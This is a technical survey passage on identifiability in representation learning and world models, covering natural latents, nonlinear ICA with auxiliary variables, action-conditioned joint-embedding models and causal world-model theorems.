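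These figures are for language models that receive the same text, so they do not explain why image models and text models come to share neighbours. Shared human data might explain it, since people write captions about the objects that photographers put in the frame, and both networks may pick up the same associations. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports some support for this from transferring activations between four language models. Concepts that often occur together clustered reliably in three of the models, but true synonyms in unfamiliar wording clustered reliably in only one. According to the paper, this fits shared statistics of the training text better than a shared understanding of meaning, though it leaves the question open.

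Testing whether models agree with the world requires comparing them with something outside the models. Huh and colleagues did this for colours. They measured how often colours occur near each other in small photographs, and separately took the representations of 20 colour words from language models. When arranged in three dimensions, both roughly matched the layout of a standard colour space based on human perception. This is better evidence of agreement with the world than a neighbour score between two networks, because neither source included the colour space. But the space describes how colours look to people, and people also named the colours and took the photographs.

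*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures cannot determine what a representation is about. In the lamp example, the same internal number could stand for the lamp, the block or either one. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) expresses the Platonic hypothesis as a shared latent space with a separate generating function for each type of data, such as images or text. It notes that most recent methods for aligning representations implicitly assume that learning inverts these functions. An identifiability theorem would have to prove this assumption.

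Even a representation that matches the world may not contain variables that a user can pick out. The 45-degree rotation of the block positions scores a perfect 1 against the true state on both neighbour overlap and CKA. Neighbour scores also miss much larger distortions. With a single position $z_1$ and many samples, a model that stores $\log\frac{z_1}{1-z_1}$ keeps almost all the same nearest neighbours as one that stores $z_1$, so a high neighbour score does not establish even linear identifiability.

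A more practical test is to connect two models and see whether one can use what the other has learned. Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Merullo and colleagues, in which a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough to produce good image captions. This shows that a linear map can carry over much of the useful content, although the map has to be learned from examples. Far less work has addressed how states change. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that predict the effects of actions, and sets out to test it with neighbour scores and connected models.

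### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that better performance implies a better representation. Their evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Because the input is a position, one can also draw every neuron's activity as a picture to see how the network builds the final image.

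One such network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and software bred variations of them. Kumar and colleagues trained a randomly initialized network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The two networks' pictures look identical.

The networks differ greatly inside. The evolved network shows left-right symmetry in its early layers and has separate neurons for the outline, eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight of the evolved network can open the mouth while leaving the rest of the skull intact, whereas changing a weight of the trained network distorts the picture.

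A model can compute a symmetric picture of a face as $F(|x|, y)$, using one function for both halves, or it can use separate functions, $F_L$ for the left and $F_R$ for the right. Both methods can produce the same picture, but an adjustment to $F$ widens both eyes, whereas an adjustment to $F_L$ widens only one. Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured when disconnected pieces represent one concept, and entangled when pieces that should be independent interfere with each other. They also looked for a hidden order that a change of coordinates might reveal, and found none.

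These networks are tiny. The skull network has four inputs (one of them constant), three outputs and 12 layers, and its evolved version computes only 24 distinct patterns. The entire training set is the 65,536 pixels of one picture, and the main comparison covers three pictures. A network that draws one skull has no second task that would reward reusing what it learned about symmetry, so the experiment leaves out the pressure that Huh and colleagues rely on most. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen with trillions of skulls and leave the question open.

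They extend their claim to large models by analogy, using evidence from the models' behaviour. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which could mean that the procedures had merged or only that the model had learned more cases.

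Later work suggests that gradient descent can do better. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result for a picture of a butterfly, then added a second network that learns to compress the first one's activations. Penalising the first network for activations the second could not compress made its activations visibly more regular. In a small transformer learning division modulo 97, the same penalty cut the training steps needed to solve unseen problems by a factor of about 12 (median of eight runs), from about 79,000. This speed-up does not account for the computation used by the second network.

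Some networks learn a separated representation without any such penalty. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers to predict sequences generated by several hidden parts. For two independent parts with three states each, a joint description of the uncertainty needs eight probabilities, while separate descriptions need two each, or four in all. The transformers learned the separate form even when they had ample room for the joint one. The data had such parts by design, so the finding does not contradict the skull example. Whether a representation fractures seems to depend on the data and the training, and neither experiment shows what happens in a large model trained on the web.

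### When one model's variables determine another's

Instead of measuring agreement after training, one can ask when it is unavoidable. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Both agents' variables must satisfy mediation, which means that they account for everything that links the two observations:

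$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Alice's variable must also satisfy redundancy, which means that either observation alone reveals it:

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda^A \mid X_2) = 0,$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. A variable with both properties is called a natural latent. If $\Lambda^A$ is one, then

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) = 0,$$

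so Bob's variable determines Alice's, whatever else it contains. Since both observations reveal Alice's variable, it is part of what links them, and Bob's variable has to account for that link. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other.

The converse also holds. Bob can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, since each trivially accounts for the link between them. Alice's variable is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it can be determined from each observation alone.

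The result tolerates small errors. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the remaining uncertainty is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$. For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The majority side is almost always the same in both batches, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The bias fully accounts for the link between the batches, so by the theorem it determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

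Now let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be photographs of the table from two cameras, and let the block positions be rounded to the nearest centimetre. If both photographs show both blocks and have nothing else in common, the positions are a natural latent, so every model that explains the link between the photographs must determine them. If the red block is hidden from one camera, models are no longer guaranteed to determine its position. If the lighting varies and affects both photographs, the positions alone no longer satisfy mediation, and the natural latent has to include the lighting.

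The guarantee is also weak in the sense used so far, because any one-to-one function of a natural latent is also a natural latent. It therefore allows the spiral and does not separate the red block from the blue one or from the lighting. Many worlds also have no natural latent. In the Gaussian world of the LeJEPA theorem, only a constant can be determined with certainty from each of two successive frames separately, so the frames have no exact natural latent. LeJEPA still recovers the state up to a rotation.

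Wentworth and Lorell suggest that limited systems will often learn natural latents, but they report no experiments on trained networks. To check the conditions in one, a researcher would first have to choose $X_1$ and $X_2$ and read a candidate variable $\Lambda$ from the network's activations. Redundancy is fairly easy to test. One trains a predictor of $\Lambda$ on each observation alone, and its average log loss on new data estimates an upper limit on $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$. Mediation is harder, because its error is

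$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) = H(X_2 \mid \Lambda) - H(X_2 \mid X_1, \Lambda).$$

For photographs, both terms on the right may be thousands of bits, and their difference has to be close to zero. Trained predictors give only an upper limit on each term, so the estimated difference can be too high or too low.

The second model would also have to make the same predictions and satisfy mediation. A layer that preserves the whole first photograph always satisfies mediation, but then the theorem implies only that the photograph determines the positions. If both models are available, training a predictor of one model's variable on the other's activations is simpler than applying the theorem. The theorem is more useful for models that nobody has trained yet, since it shows which variables such a model must still determine if it explains the same observations.

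## What must be added to recover separate causes and the effects of actions?

A natural latent may mix the red block's position with the blue block's, and LeJEPA recovers the two positions only up to a rotation. Neither result covers what happens when someone pushes a block. To separate the variables and learn the effects of actions, a learner needs signals beyond the observations or stronger assumptions about the world.

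### A signal that changes each variable differently

Suppose the recordings of the table cover several days. On each day the block positions are independent Gaussians centred on zero, but how widely each block moves depends on the day. Let $\lambda_i(\tau)$ be the inverse variance of block $i$ on day $\tau$. The density of an image depends on the density of its state and on how much $g$ stretches space there. Since $g$ is the same every day, the stretching cancels when we compare day $\tau$ with day 1:

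$$\log \frac{p_\tau(x)}{p_1(x)} = -\frac12 \sum_i \big(\lambda_i(\tau) - \lambda_i(1)\big)\, z_i^2 + c_\tau .$$

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) turns this into a training method. It divides a time series into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each observation came from. A perfect classifier must compute the log-ratios above, so by the same argument as for next-token prediction, its last layer is a linear function of the squares $z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$.

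The matrix with entries $\lambda_i(\tau) - \lambda_i(1)$ must have rank $n$, the number of latent variables. If the inverse variances are $(1, 1)$ on the first day, $(4, 1)$ on the second and $(1, 4)$ on the third, the differences are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, which are linearly independent. If they are $(1, 1)$, $(4, 4)$ and $(9, 9)$, the two blocks' mobility always changes together and the rank is only 1. The spiral would then fit every day equally well, because it preserves circular Gaussians of any width.

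Linear ICA can separate the two squares because they are independent and not Gaussian. Even the sign of each position can be recovered in principle. The images with $z_1 = 0$ divide all possible images into two halves, so one half can be labeled positive and the other negative. Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that this last step may be very difficult.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, allow any auxiliary variable $u$, such as a time index, a class label, or sound that accompanies an image. The latent variables must be independent once $u$ is known:

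$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_i q_i(z_i, u).$$

The network learns to distinguish true pairs $(x, u)$ from pairs in which $u$ comes from another observation.

To see why this can remove all mixing, suppose a second model explains the same data with variables $y$ that are also independent given $u$. Write each true variable as a function of them, $z_i = v_i(y)$. Independence means that the log-density of $y$ is a sum of separate terms, so its mixed derivative with respect to any two coordinates $y_j$ and $y_k$ is zero:

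$$0 = \sum_i \left[ q_i''(z_i, u)\, \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k} + q_i'(z_i, u)\, \frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial y_j \partial y_k} \right] + \text{a term without } u .$$

Subtracting the same equation for a reference value $u_0$ removes the last term. The $2n$ remaining unknowns are the second derivatives of $v$ and the products of its first derivatives. Another $2n$ values of $u$ give $2n$ linear equations. If these are linearly independent, every unknown must be zero, so each true variable depends on only one learned variable.

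The condition, which Hyvärinen and colleagues call the Assumption of Variability, is therefore that for every state there are $2n + 1$ values of $u$ for which the vectors

$$w(z, u_j) - w(z, u_0), \qquad w = (q_1', \dots, q_n',\; q_1'', \dots, q_n''),$$

are linearly independent. Two blocks need at least five values of $u$, and ten variables need 21.

Khemakhem and colleagues state a similar condition for distributions in which $u$ controls $k$ parameters of each latent variable. The changes in these parameters over $nk + 1$ values of $u$ must form an invertible matrix. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, $k = 2$ and the variables can be separated. They cannot be if only the means change and the variances are equal, because rotating the Gaussians gives independent Gaussians with rotated means. The cluster-based classification theorem has the same limit, since its labels change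 only the cluster centres.

Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that Gaussians with changing mean and variance are too simple to satisfy their condition. This seems to be a mistake, because the first and second derivatives of the log-density, $(\mu - z)/\sigma^2$ and $-1/\sigma^2$, can vary separately if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ do.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested their identifiable VAE on five latent variables whose distributions changed over 40 segments. It reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed. Time-contrastive learning did almost as well as the identifiable VAE on these data. But when one observed variable was nearly enough to identify the segment, time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately without separating the latent variables.

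Web data contain many possible auxiliary variables, such as dates, captions and soundtracks, but it is hard to know whether any of them meets the conditions. For example, two blocks' positions are not independent given the caption "two blocks touching", because the position of one limits where the other can be. The theory also covers only continuous observations. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed the result for discrete observations, which would include text, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

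### Recording actions and varying them

An action is an auxiliary variable that the learner may be able to choose. It also creates a second problem, which is to recover the action's effect as well as the state. Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, give conditions for both in a world where the state is standard Gaussian, $g$ is invertible and

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t ,$$

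with Gaussian noise $\xi_t$. The loss is the joint-embedding loss with recorded actions, under LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint.

The condition for recovering the state concerns the predictable part of the next state. Let $R$ be the covariance matrix of $A z_t + B a_t$. Its eigenvalues are the shares of variance that one can predict in each direction, and they must satisfy

$$\lambda_{\min}(R) > \lambda_{\max}(R)^2 .$$

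Without actions, this is the limit on differences in speed that applies to LeJEPA, and it likewise stops a nonlinear function from replacing a true variable.

Recording the actions can make the condition easier to meet. Suppose the blue block's next position is 90% predictable, and the red block follows

$$z_{t+1} = 0.6\, z_t + 0.7\, a_t + \text{noise},$$

where the pushes $a_t$ are random with variance 1. If nobody records the pushes, only 36% of the red block's variance is predictable. The square of the blue position is 81% predictable, so an encoder with two outputs does better by storing that and leaving out the red block. With recorded pushes, the red block's share rises to $0.36 + 0.49 = 85\%$, and the encoder keeps it.

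The condition for recovering the effects of actions is that actions vary even when the state stays the same. In symbols, the smallest eigenvalue of the average conditional covariance,

$$\rho = \lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(a_t \mid z_t)]\big),$$

must be positive. If both conditions hold, every model that minimises the loss recovers the state as $Qz$ and predicts the average next state correctly for every action, up to the same rotation or reflection $Q$.

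An example with one block shows why the second condition is necessary. The block follows $z_{t+1} = 0.9\, z_t + 0.4\, a_t + \text{noise}$, and the robot always pushes it back towards the centre with $a_t = -0.5\, z_t$. The recordings then satisfy $z_{t+1} = 0.7\, z_t + \text{noise}$, and all of the models below predict them perfectly.

| Model of the average next position | On the recorded actions | At $z = 1$ if the robot sets $a = 1$ |
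|---|---|---|
| $0.9\,z + 0.4\,a$ (the truth) | $0.7\,z$ | 1.3 |
| $0.7\,z$ | $0.7\,z$ | 0.7 |
| $0.5\,z - 0.4\,a$ | $0.7\,z$ | 0.1 |

One model leaves out the effect of the push and another reverses it. If the robot's rule is $a = Kz$, the data determine only the sum $A + BK$.

Adding a little randomness to the pushes makes their effect identifiable, but the data may still constrain the estimate only weakly. Suppose the random part of the action has variance $\sigma^2$, and a model's estimate of the push's effect is wrong by $d$. This mistake adds $d^2\sigma^2$ to the squared error on the recorded actions, and $d^2$ on actions whose random part has variance 1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a squared error that looks negligible in training becomes 100 times larger on the more varied actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that in general a predictor can have excess error $\delta$ in training and error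 $\delta/\rho$ on more varied actions. Not every trained network will necessarily fail this way.

Their simulations with four kinds of nonlinear observation followed the expected trend. Without random variation in the actions, models were accurate on the recorded actions but inaccurate on others, even though they had recovered the state well. More variation reduced the error on other actions, and a planner that used the model to choose action sequences got closer to its goals. The theory covers only linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and fully visible states, but the problem with unvaried actions does not depend on these assumptions. It is likely to be worst in recordings of experts, who tend to act the same way in the same situation.

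### When the predictor ignores the action

Giving a model the actions does not guarantee that it will use them. In *UWM-JEPA*, Radha and Goktas (2026) trained a joint-embedding model on a simulated system with hidden velocity. Its predictor combined a fixed part with an action-dependent part. After ordinary training, with the representation of the recorded future as the target, the action-dependent part was only about 3% as large as the fixed part.

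Radha and Goktas explain that the predictor can match the recorded future without using the action because that future already contains the action's effect. This seems incomplete, since the predictor does not see the future. If the action could not be inferred from the past, a predictor that ignored it would make errors, unless the encoder also left the action's effect out of the representation. A joint-embedding loss can allow this omission, as it did when encoders left out touch readings that were hard to predict.

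They then changed the targets. Starting from the same simulated state, they drew new action sequences at random, simulated each one, and trained the model to predict the result. The two parts of the predictor became equally large, with a ratio of 1.00. The model also had to predict the direction of the hidden velocity five steps ahead without seeing that frame. It was right 77% of the time with the correct actions and 64% with wrong ones. Always giving the more common answer would score 53%, but the model still scored 73% with no actions, so most of its advantage over that baseline came from other information.

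This method needs a simulator that can restart from the same state, which is impossible with recorded video. Radha and Goktas describe it as a controlled test, not a method for raw video.

### Separating variables with actions

Varied actions can also remove the remaining rotation. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) applies the condition on auxiliary variables to the next state, with the action as $u$. Each variable may depend on any variables in the previous state, so the blocks can influence each other with a delay of one time step. The noise in each variable must be independent of the noise in the others.

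Writing $y_t = f(x_t)$ for the representation, they minimise

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E} \log p_\phi(y_t \mid y_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) - \lambda H(y_t).$$

The first term rewards accurate prediction. The entropy $H$ is larger when the representations spread out over their permitted range, and this spread prevents collapse. If $g$ is smooth and invertible, $\lambda > 1$, and $2n + 1$ actions change the transitions in linearly independent ways, a smooth encoder that reaches the minimum recovers each latent variable separately, up to order and an invertible rescaling.

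For two blocks, five suitable actions might be a gentle push on each block, a hard push on each block, and no push. In the Gaussian version of the model, which Liu and colleagues call A-JEPA, an action can change both the average next position and the amount of noise. Changing only the average does not meet the theorem's conditions, because the second derivative $-1/\sigma^2$ then stays the same for every action. If the noise is equal in all directions, a rotated model fits just as well. The pushes must therefore change both where each block goes and how unpredictable its movement is. Ordinary robot controls may not meet this demanding condition.

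In simulations designed to meet the assumptions, the MCC rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty. The theorem requires 11 actions for even the smallest simulated worlds, which had five latent variables, so recovery was fairly good with fewer actions than the theorem requires. Recovery was worse when actions changed only the mean or only the variance. Removing observed coordinates, so that the observations no longer determined the state, lowered the MCC from 0.96 to 0.53.

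Because entropy is difficult to estimate, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a contrastive term, so their training loss does not exactly match the theorem's. Recovery was best when prediction had a weight of 0.51 and the contrastive term 0.49, and poor when prediction had less than half the weight. If the contrastive term were an exact substitute for entropy, the best setting would correspond to $\lambda \approx 0.96$, just outside the range that the theorem covers, and recovery would be poor inside that range. The results do not contradict the proof, because the substitute is only approximate, but the proof does not fully explain them.

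On images from four simulated control tasks, A-JEPA had a higher MCC than two other joint-embedding methods, LeWM and PLDM. The difference was mostly in how the models arranged the variables, not in how much information they kept. In one task, a nonlinear decoder recovered the state from PLDM with an $R^2$ of 0.989, but PLDM's MCC was only 0.485.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on video of three types of robot and tested them on two others. A-JEPA predicted its own representations 20 steps ahead with an $R^2$ above 0.90, while the other methods became much less accurate. This shows that A-JEPA's predictions remain consistent on new robots. It does not show that the representation contains the robots' true state, because a model that encodes only what is easy to predict could also score well.

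### Adding the signal after pretraining

Action logs and labels are scarcer than ordinary video, so pretraining that didn't need them would be useful. In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) freeze a trained video diffusion model and learn only a small map on top of it. They run the diffusion process backwards to convert each frame into the model's internal representation $r$, then train the map with the contrastive methods of Hyvärinen and his colleagues, using time or another auxiliary signal.

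The main assumption is that $r$ is a smooth, invertible function of the true state. We can then treat $r$ as the observation and apply the theorems on auxiliary variables unchanged, provided their other conditions hold, such as enough variation across contexts. Any final unmixing by linear ICA is still required. The guarantee therefore comes from the auxiliary signal. The diffusion model only has to preserve the state, which raw images would also do if they were an invertible function of it. The diffusion model's practical advantage is that it can still generate video.

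The experiments tested this in simulation on falling objects, a robot, and Microduck, a two-legged robot that receives speed commands. The table shows results for the version based on time-contrastive learning. $R^2$ measures how well a nonlinear regression recovers the state, and F1 measures how accurately the method finds which variables affect which others one step later, with 1 as a perfect score.

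| Dataset | $R^2$ | MCC | F1 for the causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling objects | 0.998 | 0.694 | 1.000 |
| Robot | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.917 |
| Microduck | 1.000 | 0.628 | 0.769 |

The representation preserves almost everything about the state, but its coordinates do not match the separate variables. The theorem guarantees a match when its conditions hold, so either the conditions fail in these worlds or training did not reach the optimum. Sandilya and colleagues say that the method may recover mixtures or blocks of variables when the conditions hold only approximately. Their guarantee also does not cover arbitrary contrastive training on diffusion representations.

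The theorem on causal graphs uses derivatives. If the next value of variable $i$ is a function of the current variables plus independent noise, the derivative of that function with respect to variable $j$ is zero exactly when $j$ does not affect $i$. This works only after the variables have been separated. In the experiments, the researchers made the task much easier by first aligning the representation with the known state variables and telling every method how many causes each variable had. On falling objects, one competing method had an MCC of only 0.129 and still reached a graph F1 of 0.800, so a good graph score is weak evidence that a method has recovered the variables.

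For Microduck, Sandilya and colleagues also predicted the effect of changing a speed command over one second. For a command to move backwards, the predicted effect had the right direction and general course but was too small. The prediction for a sideways command was closer. They note that these tests covered only simulated systems and commands that did not respond to the robot's state, and that the theorems assume unlimited data.

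Other additions to frozen models use measurements of the state itself. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compress the features of a frozen image model and align part of the result with a robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. They prove that the whole representation recovers the state up to an invertible map, and that the aligned part recovers the measured physical variables up to a linear map and a shift. This stronger guarantee covers only variables that the robot's sensors already measure.

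*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adds a module that learns a causal graph, and proves that the module finds the correct graph if training ties its variables to the true simulator state. On a benchmark of three bodies attracting each other, the module on average doubled how often eight models picked out the correct future after an intervention. Many errors remained because the models had scored low before. In one case the score rose from 11% to 41%.

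### What capable agents must have learned

What an agent can do can also show what it must have learned. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that has to make good decisions after many different changes to its environment. A change may set a single variable, or choose at random between several such settings, and the agent knows which change has occurred. The paper proves that in almost all environments, an agent that always makes the best decision must have learned the causal relations among the variables that affect its reward. Anyone who observed its decisions under all these changes could reconstruct those relations.

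Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether the blue block will end up on the left or the right. In one world the red block drags the blue one, so placing the red block on the left puts the blue one on the left with probability 0.8. In another world the blue block drags the red one, so placing the red block has no effect on the blue one, which ends up on the left with probability 0.5. An experimenter places the red block on the left with probability $q$, and otherwise places the blue block on the right. In the first world, "left" is the better guess when $0.8\,q > 0.5$, so the best agent switches from "right" to "left" at $q = 0.625$. In the second world, "left" is never the better guess. Whether the agent switches therefore shows which block drags the other, and the value of $q$ at which it switches shows how strong the effect is.

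One theorem shows that agents slightly worse than optimal must have learned an approximately correct model. It assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its reward, so it covers guessing where a block will go but not pushing it.

Richens and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents that do act on their environment. They assume that the agent fully observes a finite set of states, can get from any state to any other, and nearly always does about as well as possible on goals with many steps. One can then estimate the transition probabilities from its choices. For example, the agent might choose between two goals for 100 pushes, either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. If each push succeeds with probability 0.7, the best agent's choice changes at about $k = 70$. Longer goals give more precise estimates. An agent that can pursue only one-step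 goals need not contain a model of these probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely the action is to succeed.

These theorems show that a model must have learned the effects of actions if it can reliably pursue many long goals or adapt to many changes. They do not imply that a model trained only to predict will learn those effects. The model that reverses the effect of a push predicts the robot's recordings perfectly, but an agent that relied on it would push the wrong way. Passive recordings alone may not determine the effects of actions, so a pretrained model with these abilities would have to learn them from varied actions in the data, from descriptions of what actions do, or through an inductive bias that happens to be right.

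The theorems also assume that someone has already specified the variables. An agent could store the state as a spiral and still make every decision correctly and reveal the right transition probabilities. General competence would therefore be evidence that the agent has a model of the environment, but not that a user can read the red block's position from the agent's representation.

### What each addition costs

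Some additions rely on an assumption about the world instead of extra signals such as labels or actions, as LeJEPA's Gaussian regulariser does. DSReg uses sparse effects on the observations to remove a rotation. *Provably Learning Task-Relevant World Representation* proves that a simple sparsity penalty can separate the variables relevant to a task from the rest. This result requires neither interventions nor a particular form of distribution, but it separates only the two groups, not the individual variables within them.

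| Addition | What it can provide | What it costs in data | Use at pretraining scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action logs | Predictions for each action instead of an average over the recorded behaviour | A record of every action, including anything else that influenced both action and outcome | Possible for robots, driving and games, but most web video has no such record |
| Varied actions | The effects of actions; also separate variables, if the actions change both averages and noise in enough ways | Random exploration or a simulator, with at least $2n + 1$ suitable actions to separate $n$ variables | Practical in simulators, slow or risky on physical robots, impossible for existing video |
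| Time or labels | Separate variables, or only a linear mixture if just the averages change | Many contexts that affect each variable differently | Timestamps and captions are plentiful, but it is hard to check that they meet the conditions |
| Measurements of the state | The measured variables, up to a linear map and a shift | Sensor readings or simulator states | Easiest as a small step after generic pretraining |
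| Sparsity | Removal of a rotation, or separation of relevant from irrelevant variables | No labels for individual variables, but the world must have the assumed sparse structure | Promising, but the tests of DSReg used simulated or rendered data |
| Distribution regularisers | The state up to a rotation | Pairs of observations from a nearly Gaussian world whose variables change at similar speeds | Already practical, though web data probably do not meet the assumptions |
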